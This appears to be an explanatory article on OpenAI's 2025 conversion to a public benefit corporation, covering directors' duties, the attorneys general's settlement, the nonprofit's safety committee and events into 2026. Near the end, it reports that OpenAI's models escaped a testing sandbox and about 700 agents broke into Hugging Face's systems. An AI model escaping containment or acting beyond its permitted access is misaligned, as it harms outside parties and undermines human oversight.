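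Chan Loui wanted OpenAI to fix its narrow definition of an independent director at the same time, since even someone married to a shareholder could count as independent. Nonprofit directors ordinarily disclose such indirect interests on conflict-of-interest forms. She also suggested that an outside body with no stake in any AI company might appoint some of the directors. She based this idea on a failed California bill that proposed an independent commission drawn from the University of California.

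### Whitmer's three objections

Whitmer, who recorded his episode a week later, thought the announcement had changed little by default. His first objection concerned the duties of the PBC's directors. Under the LLC's operating agreement, the business's duty to the mission and the Charter took "precedence over any obligation to generate a profit". A PBC's directors have a different legal duty, and they cannot set it aside out of loyalty to whoever appointed them. If the nonprofit dismissed them for favouring profit, their replacements would have the same duty and might feel bound to make the same decision.

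The statute largely supports him. The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* requires directors to balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company materially affects, and the public benefit named in its certificate. OpenAI's lawyers conceded this in their letter to Bonta and presented it as an advantage, arguing that it made the company accountable to investors.

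But the law gives directors more freedom than the podcast implied. In its summary of the episode, 80,000 Hours wrote that by default directors "cannot legally prioritise public interest over profits". Under the Code, a director's balancing decision is lawful if it is informed and disinterested, unless "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve" it. A board that delayed a dangerous model on expert advice would surely pass that test, but so might a board that considered the same advice and released the model. Dorff and Whitmer (2025) described the problem more accurately a month later in *OpenAI Must Remain Accountable to the Public and its Charitable Purpose*, writing that Delaware law permits a PBC's board to choose profit over purpose.

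Whitmer's second objection was that the nonprofit would lose direct control. As manager of the LLC, it had its "hand on the lever", but as a shareholder in a PBC it would only decide who ran the company. The PBC's board would run it, and would hire and fire the chief executive unless the founding documents gave that power to the nonprofit. In the May letter, the coalition quoted a Delaware Supreme Court opinion that a voting majority "does not in itself place a shareholder in a position of active control".

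When Whitmer spoke, it was still undecided whether the nonprofit would be able to dismiss the PBC's directors, according to Bloomberg. OpenAI's lawyers settled the question two days later. Dorff and Whitmer replied in June that the promised powers were necessary but far from sufficient. The lawyers had given mission changes and sales of the company as examples of decisions that needed the nonprofit's consent, but had not mentioned the release of a model.

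The week before, Wiblin had raised the counterargument that the nonprofit might be losing a power it would never have used, since owners rarely intervene in a company's individual decisions and usually exert control by threatening to replace the chief executive. Chan Loui answered that she most wanted the nonprofit to have the power to stop or slow a particular project, which was probably more workable than the power to dismiss the chief executive. The board's failed dismissal of Altman in November 2023 supports her.

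Finally, Whitmer objected that enforcement would pass from the attorneys general to shareholders. The attorneys general supervise charities because charities have no shareholders to do so, but the attorneys general have no similar authority over a PBC that neglects its public benefit. Under the Code, directors also owe no duty to the people the public benefit is meant to help. Only shareholders who together own at least 2% of the company can sue over the balancing requirement. At OpenAI's $300 billion valuation, that was $6 billion worth of stock, though $2 million worth would be enough if the company were listed on a national exchange. Most shareholders that large would be investors with a financial reason to want profit given more weight.

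Whitmer said that in more than a decade, no shareholder had won a reported case to enforce a PBC's public benefit. Courts generally defer to directors' business judgment. He also thought a lawsuit could be useless against a dangerous AI system because it would come after the harm.

This record is weaker evidence about OpenAI than it sounds. The nonprofit would own enough stock to sue, but a shareholder that can dismiss the whole board seldom needs to sue. If the nonprofit's directors failed to use their power to dismiss the board, the attorneys general could still take action against them. Enforcement would therefore become slower and less direct, but the episode summary went too far in saying the attorneys general would be "powerless to act". Dorff and Whitmer later warned, more carefully, that the attorneys general might end up commanding a nonprofit that could not carry out their orders.

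### An unsafe model under three structures

Whitmer illustrated the difference with a hypothetical case in which the business is about to release a model that appears unsafe but would make a lot of money.

Under the LLC, the nonprofit can order the business to stop. Investors have little ground to complain, because they signed agreements that put the mission first. If the nonprofit's directors fail in their duty by letting the release go ahead, either attorney general can sue them.

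In a standard PBC, the PBC's board decides whether to release the model, and it has to weigh the danger against the revenue. The board may well hold the model back, and the law would protect it if it did. If the board decides to release it, the nonprofit can dismiss the directors, provided it has the votes and finds out in time, and hope the new ones decide differently. Otherwise it can sue. Wiblin imagined a court ruling three years later that the company should have given somewhat more weight to the public interest.

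Under the protections the two guests proposed, the PBC's certificate would require its directors to put safety ahead of profit in a case like this, and a contract would let the nonprofit veto the release. The attorneys general could then hold the nonprofit's directors responsible for failing to use the veto. This would come close to the control the nonprofit had over the LLC, but only if the nonprofit knew what the company was about to do. Chan Loui considered the board's access to "full and candid information" the biggest open question, and she and Whitmer wanted the board to have the resources to judge what it was told.

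### Whether investors would be bound

Chan Loui and Whitmer differed on how well such protections would hold up. Wiblin asked Chan Loui whether investors could sue a PBC for neglecting profit. She replied that OpenAI's investors had already agreed to many limits on their influence and could do so again, as long as the lawyers made it very clear from the start which rights the investors did not have.

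Whitmer was less confident. An LLC agreement can rewrite its manager's duties quite freely, but a corporation's certificate cannot contradict Delaware law, which defines a PBC by its duty to balance competing interests. He thought the certificate would have to leave some balancing in place, perhaps with "a really heavy thumb on the scale" for the mission in critical decisions such as the release of a frontier model. Shareholders could challenge whatever the drafters wrote, and the result would be hard to predict because there was little case law.

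In the letter he co-signed that week, the coalition went further and asked that the certificate make all other interests, including those of shareholders, subordinate to the mission. A rule limited to safety would be easier to defend, because directors could still balance everything else. OpenAI and the attorneys general eventually chose this form, according to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025). Chan Loui's contractual veto might avoid some of the difficulty, because the PBC's directors could balance interests as the law requires, and the nonprofit, which has a duty only to its charitable purpose, could still use its veto.

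### The legal status of the Charter

Wiblin said in the Whitmer episode that the business had created the Charter and might easily change it, but he later recorded a correction over the passage. The nonprofit had established the Charter in 2018, and only the nonprofit could change it. The LLC's operating agreement also required the business to put the Charter ahead of profit, so the Charter had legal force as well as moral weight.

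That force came from an agreement that the conversion would replace. Whitmer warned that unless OpenAI wrote the Charter into the PBC's certificate, it would be just "a thing on OpenAI's website". If OpenAI did include it, the commitments would be more secure than before, and every future investor would know about them.

The promise to stop competing and assist a rival was the hardest to carry over. Under the Charter, a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the rival will succeed within two years. Chan Loui doubted that OpenAI would ever act on the promise and was unsure whether it was worth fighting for. She suggested that a truly independent nonprofit could instead give money to a competitor. Wiblin thought OpenAI could at least promise to coordinate with other companies so that none of them felt pressure to release a system too early.

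OpenAI did not say in its announcement or its letter to Bonta whether the PBC would adopt the Charter. Its lawyers promised that the PBC would have the same mission, but described that mission as "to develop AGI that benefits all of humanity". The nonprofit's certificate uses the word "ensure" instead of "develop" and does not commit OpenAI to developing AGI itself. Under the Charter, OpenAI would also fulfil its mission by helping someone else achieve it, which is hard to reconcile with the lawyers' wording.

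### What the coalition asked of the attorneys general

The coalition made two demands in the May letter. The first was that the PBC's certificate give its directors and officers a primary fiduciary duty to the mission and the Charter, in terms at least as strong and detailed as those in the LLC agreement.

The second was a way to enforce that duty, and OpenAI had two options. It could give the nonprofit at least the powers it had over the LLC, starting with the power to dismiss the PBC's directors and executives, and protect those powers from later amendment or dilution. The attorneys general could then oversee the company through the nonprofit. Alternatively, OpenAI could write a separate enforcement system into the certificate, as independent and robust as the attorneys general's own oversight.

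Whitmer said the separate enforcer would have to come from outside OpenAI, have no financial conflicts, and have enough money to take on one of the world's largest companies. Wiblin doubted that any such body could match a state's power. Whitmer shared the concern and thought the easiest solution was to preserve the current role of the attorneys general.

The coalition left the profit cap and the ownership of AGI out of its demands, but warned that giving them up could transfer extraordinary wealth and power to investors. Whitmer told 80,000 Hours that he had never seen OpenAI publish an estimate of the value of profits above the cap. He thought the attorneys general could insist on a fair price for those profits, because protecting charitable assets is part of their job. He preferred that the nonprofit keep its rights to AGI rather than put a price on them. He doubted that the attorneys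 general could force OpenAI to publish the LLC agreement.

Whitmer also said that, contrary to a common impression, neither attorney general had to approve the restructuring in advance, as far as he knew. But either could sue to stop or undo it, as Jennings had already warned in Musk's case, so he expected that OpenAI would not go ahead with anything they opposed.

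## The October 2025 settlement and what followed

OpenAI completed its restructuring on 28 October 2025, after both attorneys general agreed not to object. Bonta signed a memorandum of understanding with OpenAI and Jennings issued a "Statement of No Objection" with largely the same conditions. In a statement for Not For Private Gain, Whitmer and three colleagues counted 20 concessions, which he went through on the podcast on 4 November.

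### What OpenAI agreed to

The most important concession to Whitmer concerned the duties of the PBC's directors. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the PBC's certificate must require its board to consider only the mission on "safety and security issues", and to ignore shareholders' financial interests "or any other interest". In May, Whitmer had expected Delaware law to require some balancing of interests even on these issues. The drafters removed it by relying on section 141(a) of the state's corporation law, which lets a certificate alter a board's usual powers and duties. On everything else, the directors balance interests as in any PBC. Not For Private Gain regretted that the rule did not cover other decisions in which profit and mission might conflict, such as lobbying.

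The nonprofit holds Class N shares, which give its board the sole right to appoint the PBC's directors and the right to remove them. The PBC needs the nonprofit's written approval to change its mission, sell material assets or create new shares with the right to vote for directors.

Investors can also remove directors by a two-thirds shareholder vote, but no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. Wiblin imagined investors dismissing mission-minded directors as fast as the nonprofit appointed them. Whitmer was less worried because the nonprofit could vote its 26% of the shares against a removal. Holders of about 90% of the remaining shares would then have to vote for it.

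The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee has the strongest power in the settlement. It can require the company to reduce a risk, "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems", even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release. The PBC must also sign a contract giving the committee an "effective approval right" over the PBC's actions on safety and security. The committee's chair, the Carnegie Mellon computer scientist Zico Kolter, cannot sit on the PBC's board but can attend its meetings and see the information its directors receive. OpenAI has not published the contract or the September 2024 board resolution that sets out the committee's authority. Whitmer thought the committee could arguably decide what counts as a safety issue, which would make its power very broad.

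The attorneys general also kept a direct role. Members of the nonprofit's board must be available to meet with the California attorney general's office twice a year, and senior PBC staff must be available every quarter. The nonprofit must give 21 days' notice before consenting to a change of control, a new mission for the PBC, a reduction in its Class N rights or a move of either headquarters out of California. It must also pay for any experts the attorney general hires to review such a change. The PBC must publish a report on its progress toward the mission at least once a year, whereas Delaware law requires an ordinary PBC to report only to its shareholders, every two years.

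OpenAI kept the Charter too, including the promise to assist a rival. 80,000 Hours' episode summary calls that promise "binding", which is too strong. Whitmer had wanted the Charter written into the PBC's certificate, but OpenAI did not do this. The PBC agreed only to publish the Charter as its principles for carrying out the mission. A lawyer in Jennings's office nevertheless called it one of the key concessions, so the attorneys general may well refer to it when they judge OpenAI's conduct.

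### What the nonprofit received

The nonprofit received 26% of the PBC, a stake worth about $130 billion, which implies a value of $500 billion for the whole company. It also received a warrant that entitles it to more shares if the value of the PBC's shares rises at least tenfold within 15 years. OpenAI did not disclose how many shares the warrant covers, saying only that the stake and warrant together position the nonprofit to be the "single largest long-term beneficiary" of OpenAI's success.

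Whitmer could not tell whether the exchange was fair because he did not know the value of either side. The nonprofit had given up its right to all profits above the cap, which OpenAI had changed over the years without publishing the details. In return, the nonprofit had received a warrant of unknown size. Whitmer thought most people would be happy with the deal if the warrant was large enough to match the old claim on extreme profits, but that the public had lost an enormous sum if it was a "fig leaf". Wiblin suspected that OpenAI would have advertised the figure if it were generous.

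Both men were somewhat reassured by the involvement of financial advisers. Jennings had hired the investment bank Moelis & Company, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), and the nonprofit reportedly had its own bankers. Whitmer understood that Jennings's consent depended on her advisers finding the terms fair, and he doubted they would have accepted an embarrassingly small warrant. But advisers in this position normally judge whether a price falls within a reasonable range, which leaves open whether the nonprofit could have got more. Bonta's agreement also relied on information OpenAI supplied.

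Not For Private Gain raised a different objection, that the warrant rewards the nonprofit for speed when the public might need caution. The effect is probably modest, because growing tenfold in 15 years takes about 17% a year and the nonprofit's $130 billion in shares already gives it a large financial interest in the company's growth.

### OpenAI's account of the deal

In *Built to benefit everyone*, Taylor (2025) presented the restructuring as a simplification that left the nonprofit in control and gave it "a direct path to major resources before AGI arrives". Such a path addresses a real weakness of the old arrangement, under which the nonprofit might have waited decades for profits above the cap. The nonprofit committed an initial $25 billion to health and curing diseases, and to "technical solutions to AI resilience". Altman received no equity, contrary to the reports of 2024. Wiblin,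 who had raised the possibility of Altman receiving equity in earlier episodes, said either he had been wrong or the plans had changed.

OpenAI set no timetable for the $25 billion and did not explain where the cash would come from. Wiblin pointed out that selling shares to pay for grants would shrink the 26% stake. He was also surprised that the attorneys general had accepted medical research, which has only a loose connection to AGI. The resilience programme fits the charitable purpose much better, but Whitmer wondered whether a nonprofit so close to OpenAI would fund research that might hurt the company's sales.

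Wiblin also noticed that OpenAI had said little in its announcement about the concessions to the attorneys general. He wondered whether the company wanted to avoid drawing investors' attention to them, but Whitmer declined to guess.

### Whitmer's three baselines

Whitmer thought the settlement was plainly better than the December 2024 plan, but found it harder to call it a great deal compared with the structure OpenAI already had. Whitmer called it "just a bad deal" compared with what OpenAI should have been, because a company that had accepted profit as a means of serving its mission now treated profit partly as an end.

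The middle comparison is the most disputed. A listener argued that the nonprofit's old control had never been real, and that narrower powers, deliberately agreed and overseen by two attorneys general, might be stronger in practice. Whitmer called this reasonable. A year earlier, it had been unclear whether either attorney general was paying attention to OpenAI as a charity, and now both had specific terms to enforce.

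Wiblin then made the best case he could for the deal. If the nonprofit's directors trusted the safety committee and thought OpenAI more responsible than its rivals, they would want it to stay at the frontier. They might give up control over ordinary business, and over profits from AGI, to attract the investment needed. Whitmer replied that OpenAI had not seemed to struggle for money or talent under the old structure, though he lacked the data to settle the question. He also rejected the premise that the mission required OpenAI to be first. Wiblin did not accept his own argument, since he rated OpenAI's record on safety below Anthropic's and probably below Google's.

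Asked why the attorneys general had not pushed harder, Whitmer mentioned the political pressures on elected officials, as well as press reports that OpenAI had implicitly threatened to leave California. OpenAI's promise to keep its headquarters there is the first item in Bonta's memorandum.

### The claim on AGI

Whitmer objected most to the nonprofit losing its exclusive claim on AGI. Under the old terms, Microsoft's licence excluded AGI, so the nonprofit could have decided not to commercialise it. Under the terms announced in October 2025, the PBC can sell AGI for the benefit of its investors. Microsoft keeps its rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, including after AGI, and may pursue AGI independently. Its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods last until AGI is verified or until 2030, whichever comes first, according to Fortune (2025). Microsoft gave up its claim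 to OpenAI's consumer hardware and its position as exclusive cloud provider, and OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services.

Whitmer called this a "poignant loss" because OpenAI had been founded to keep AGI away from a profit-driven organisation. He found it hard to see how the nonprofit could ensure that AGI benefits everyone while licensing it to a company the nonprofit does not control. The nonprofit keeps its powers over safety after AGI, but they do not let it decide who receives the gains.

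How much this matters depends on what AGI turns out to be. If it arrives suddenly and gives its owner extraordinary wealth and power, the nonprofit has lost the right to intervene at the most important moment. If AI spreads gradually through the economy as a product, there may never be such a moment. Whitmer thought a sudden arrival was likely enough for the loss to matter. Wiblin was less sure, partly because he expected government taxation to do more than any charity to share the benefits.

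### Whether the committee would use its power

On 4 November the committee had four members: Kolter; Adam D'Angelo, the co-founder of Quora; Paul Nakasone, a retired general with a background in cybersecurity; and Nicole Seligman, a former president of Sony. Whitmer thought it quite a good team, but he worried that four part-time volunteers without staff would have to supervise a company making multibillion-dollar deals very quickly, and would face immense pressure if they tried to block a valuable product.

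The committee could get help under the settlement, which requires the PBC to provide the nonprofit with staff, models and other resources free of charge. If the two disagree about what the nonprofit reasonably needs, the nonprofit's board decides. But anyone the committee borrowed would still be an employee of the company under review, so borrowed staff are a poor substitute for its own.

All the nonprofit's directors except Kolter also sat on the PBC's board, with a different duty in each role. Whitmer saw one advantage in this, since the people who gave an order as nonprofit directors would also receive it as PBC directors. He would still have preferred about two shared directors and the rest separate. Several directors also had indirect interests in OpenAI's success. D'Angelo's company resells access to its models, Taylor runs a start-up that depends on such models, and Adebayo Ogunlesi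 has investments in energy, which AI companies buy in huge amounts. The attorneys general required a majority of the PBC's directors to have no interest that "could compromise their judgment". This test was stricter than OpenAI's old one, but they left the PBC's own board to apply it.

Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen was much more dismissive, telling The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because it had never imposed its values on the business. An obvious counterexample is that the nonprofit's board fired Altman in 2023, although his reinstatement within days supports Weissman's view that its control was illusory.

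### New routes to enforcement

Whitmer thought the settlement had made OpenAI easier to sue. Either attorney general could now go to court over a broken condition, and Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era* noted that both had expressly reserved that right. California's disputes would go to the Superior Court in San Francisco, and OpenAI cannot end the memorandum without the attorney general's consent.

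Shareholders with 2% of the company, worth about $10 billion at the time of the deal, could sue the PBC's board. Whitmer thought they would have a better chance than shareholders of an ordinary PBC, because a board that may consider only the mission is not allowed to weigh revenue against a safety risk. The plaintiffs would still have to prove what the directors had considered, so Not For Private Gain wanted the attorneys general to make the committee record its reasons for each important decision at the time.

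Whitmer gave public advocacy much of the credit for the outcome. He said the attorneys general had "wind at their back" from groups such as his, which had explained why dry questions of corporate governance mattered for a company expecting to build AGI. He noticed that one of the agreements included "primacy", an unusual term that his coalition had used. This is slight evidence from someone with a stake in the answer, and Whitmer admitted that nobody could know what would have happened otherwise. Jennings had begun her review in October 2024, six months before the coalition's first letter.

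### Events up to December 2026

Whitmer had listed signs that would show whether the nonprofit was taking its new role seriously, starting with whether it hired staff. The nonprofit hired its first full-time employees in March 2026, almost five months after the restructuring, and later brought in the OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba to lead its resilience work and the grantmaker Jacob Trefethen to lead life sciences. But when Not For Private Gain (2026) checked OpenAI's compliance in early September, it found no public evidence that anyone was employed to help the committee oversee the company, and the nonprofit still had no chief executive. In court in May, Taylor had described the nonprofit as a "grantmaking organization" and the PBC as the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety", which is hard to reconcile with a settlement that gives the nonprofit the final word on safety.

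Its grantmaking also started slowly. The nonprofit gave $40.5 million to 208 American charities in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI’s Foundation to Donate $40.5 Million to US Nonprofits* (2025). It then pledged $1 billion, according to Fortune's *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1 billion* (2026), and planned to spend at least that much within a year. The $1 billion was about 0.5% of its stake, which had grown to nearly $200 billion. A private foundation would have to pay out about 5%, but Ellen Aprill's *Is OpenAI Foundation a Private Foundation?* explains that the nonprofit still qualifies as a public charity, which has no such minimum.

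In July, David Vélez, who runs the digital bank Nubank, and Robin Vince, who runs the bank BNY, joined both OpenAI boards as the company considered a stock market listing in 2027 (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*). Both banks are significant customers of OpenAI.

In September, Paul Christiano joined the nonprofit's board and the safety committee, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *OpenAI宣布知名AI末日论者加入董事会 安全审查持续收紧* (2026). While at OpenAI, Christiano helped develop a standard method of training language models from human feedback. He then left and founded the Alignment Research Center. He said there was a substantial risk of a catastrophic loss of control over AI in the very near future, and that OpenAI was not on track to reduce that risk to an acceptable level. His appointment was close to the one Whitmer had hoped for.

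Christiano's appointment may also have met a requirement that the nonprofit have, by late October 2026, a second director besides Kolter who did not sit on the PBC's board. The announcement concerned only the nonprofit's board, and if Christiano stayed off the PBC's, his appointment would satisfy Delaware's condition. California's wording is less clear because it refers to a "current" nonprofit director, which could mean someone already serving when the parties signed.

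OpenAI has not published the terms of the warrant, but a tax filing gives a first indication of its value. At the end of 2025 the nonprofit held $140.2 billion in equity and rights to another $26.8 billion in shares, according to a New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). Those rights are probably the warrant. If so, it added almost a fifth to the value of the nonprofit's stake. Outsiders still cannot compare the warrant with what the nonprofit gave up, because they don't know the number of shares or the history of the profit cap.

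By early September, OpenAI had not published its first annual report on the mission, which the coalition expected around the end of October. It also had not released the committee's founding resolution or explained how it would carry out the promise to assist a rival.

The best evidence that the committee has used its power is Kolter's testimony in Musk's lawsuit in May 2026. He said the committee had twice formally requested a delay to a model, and had caused other delays by asking for more information before its final review. He reported no resistance. This partly answers Weissman, but a company may accept a short delay much more readily than a refusal, and Kolter's account does not make clear how long the delays lasted or what prompted them.

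A more serious test came that summer, when OpenAI's models escaped an isolated testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. About 700 AI agents carried out more than 17,000 actions over a weekend. OpenAI's staff had linked suspicious activity to the testing on 27 June but advised that stopping it "was not required". On 4 July the agents crashed an internal server, and three days later the company resumed its cyber evaluations. OpenAI took a week to realise that its own models were responsible, and did so only after Hugging Face had made the breach public.

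Not For Private Gain listed the mission-only rule as "potentially noncompliant" because of this and other incidents. Poor monitoring alone does not prove a breach, since the rule governs what directors may consider and employees seem to have made most of these decisions. Much depends on what the directors knew, and OpenAI has not disclosed whether anyone told the committee about the earlier escapes, even though the committee's remit covers how OpenAI develops its models as well as how it releases them. OpenAI said afterwards that the committee would oversee the investigation. It also paused some work on its next model, Astra, because of the model's hacking abilities, then released it in early September. The committee had the final say on that release, but 凤凰网 reported that Kolter had not commented publicly on the summer's incidents.

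The coalition's September review recorded no enforcement action by either attorney general under the agreements. The attorneys general meet regularly with OpenAI, but the dates and content of those meetings are not public, so they may have pressed the company in private. A stock market listing would give them more to examine. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that the Class N powers and the committee's contractual rights would remain in force after a listing. The requirement for the nonprofit's consent protects the Class N shares, but the committee's approval right depends on a contract that only OpenAI and the attorneys general can read.
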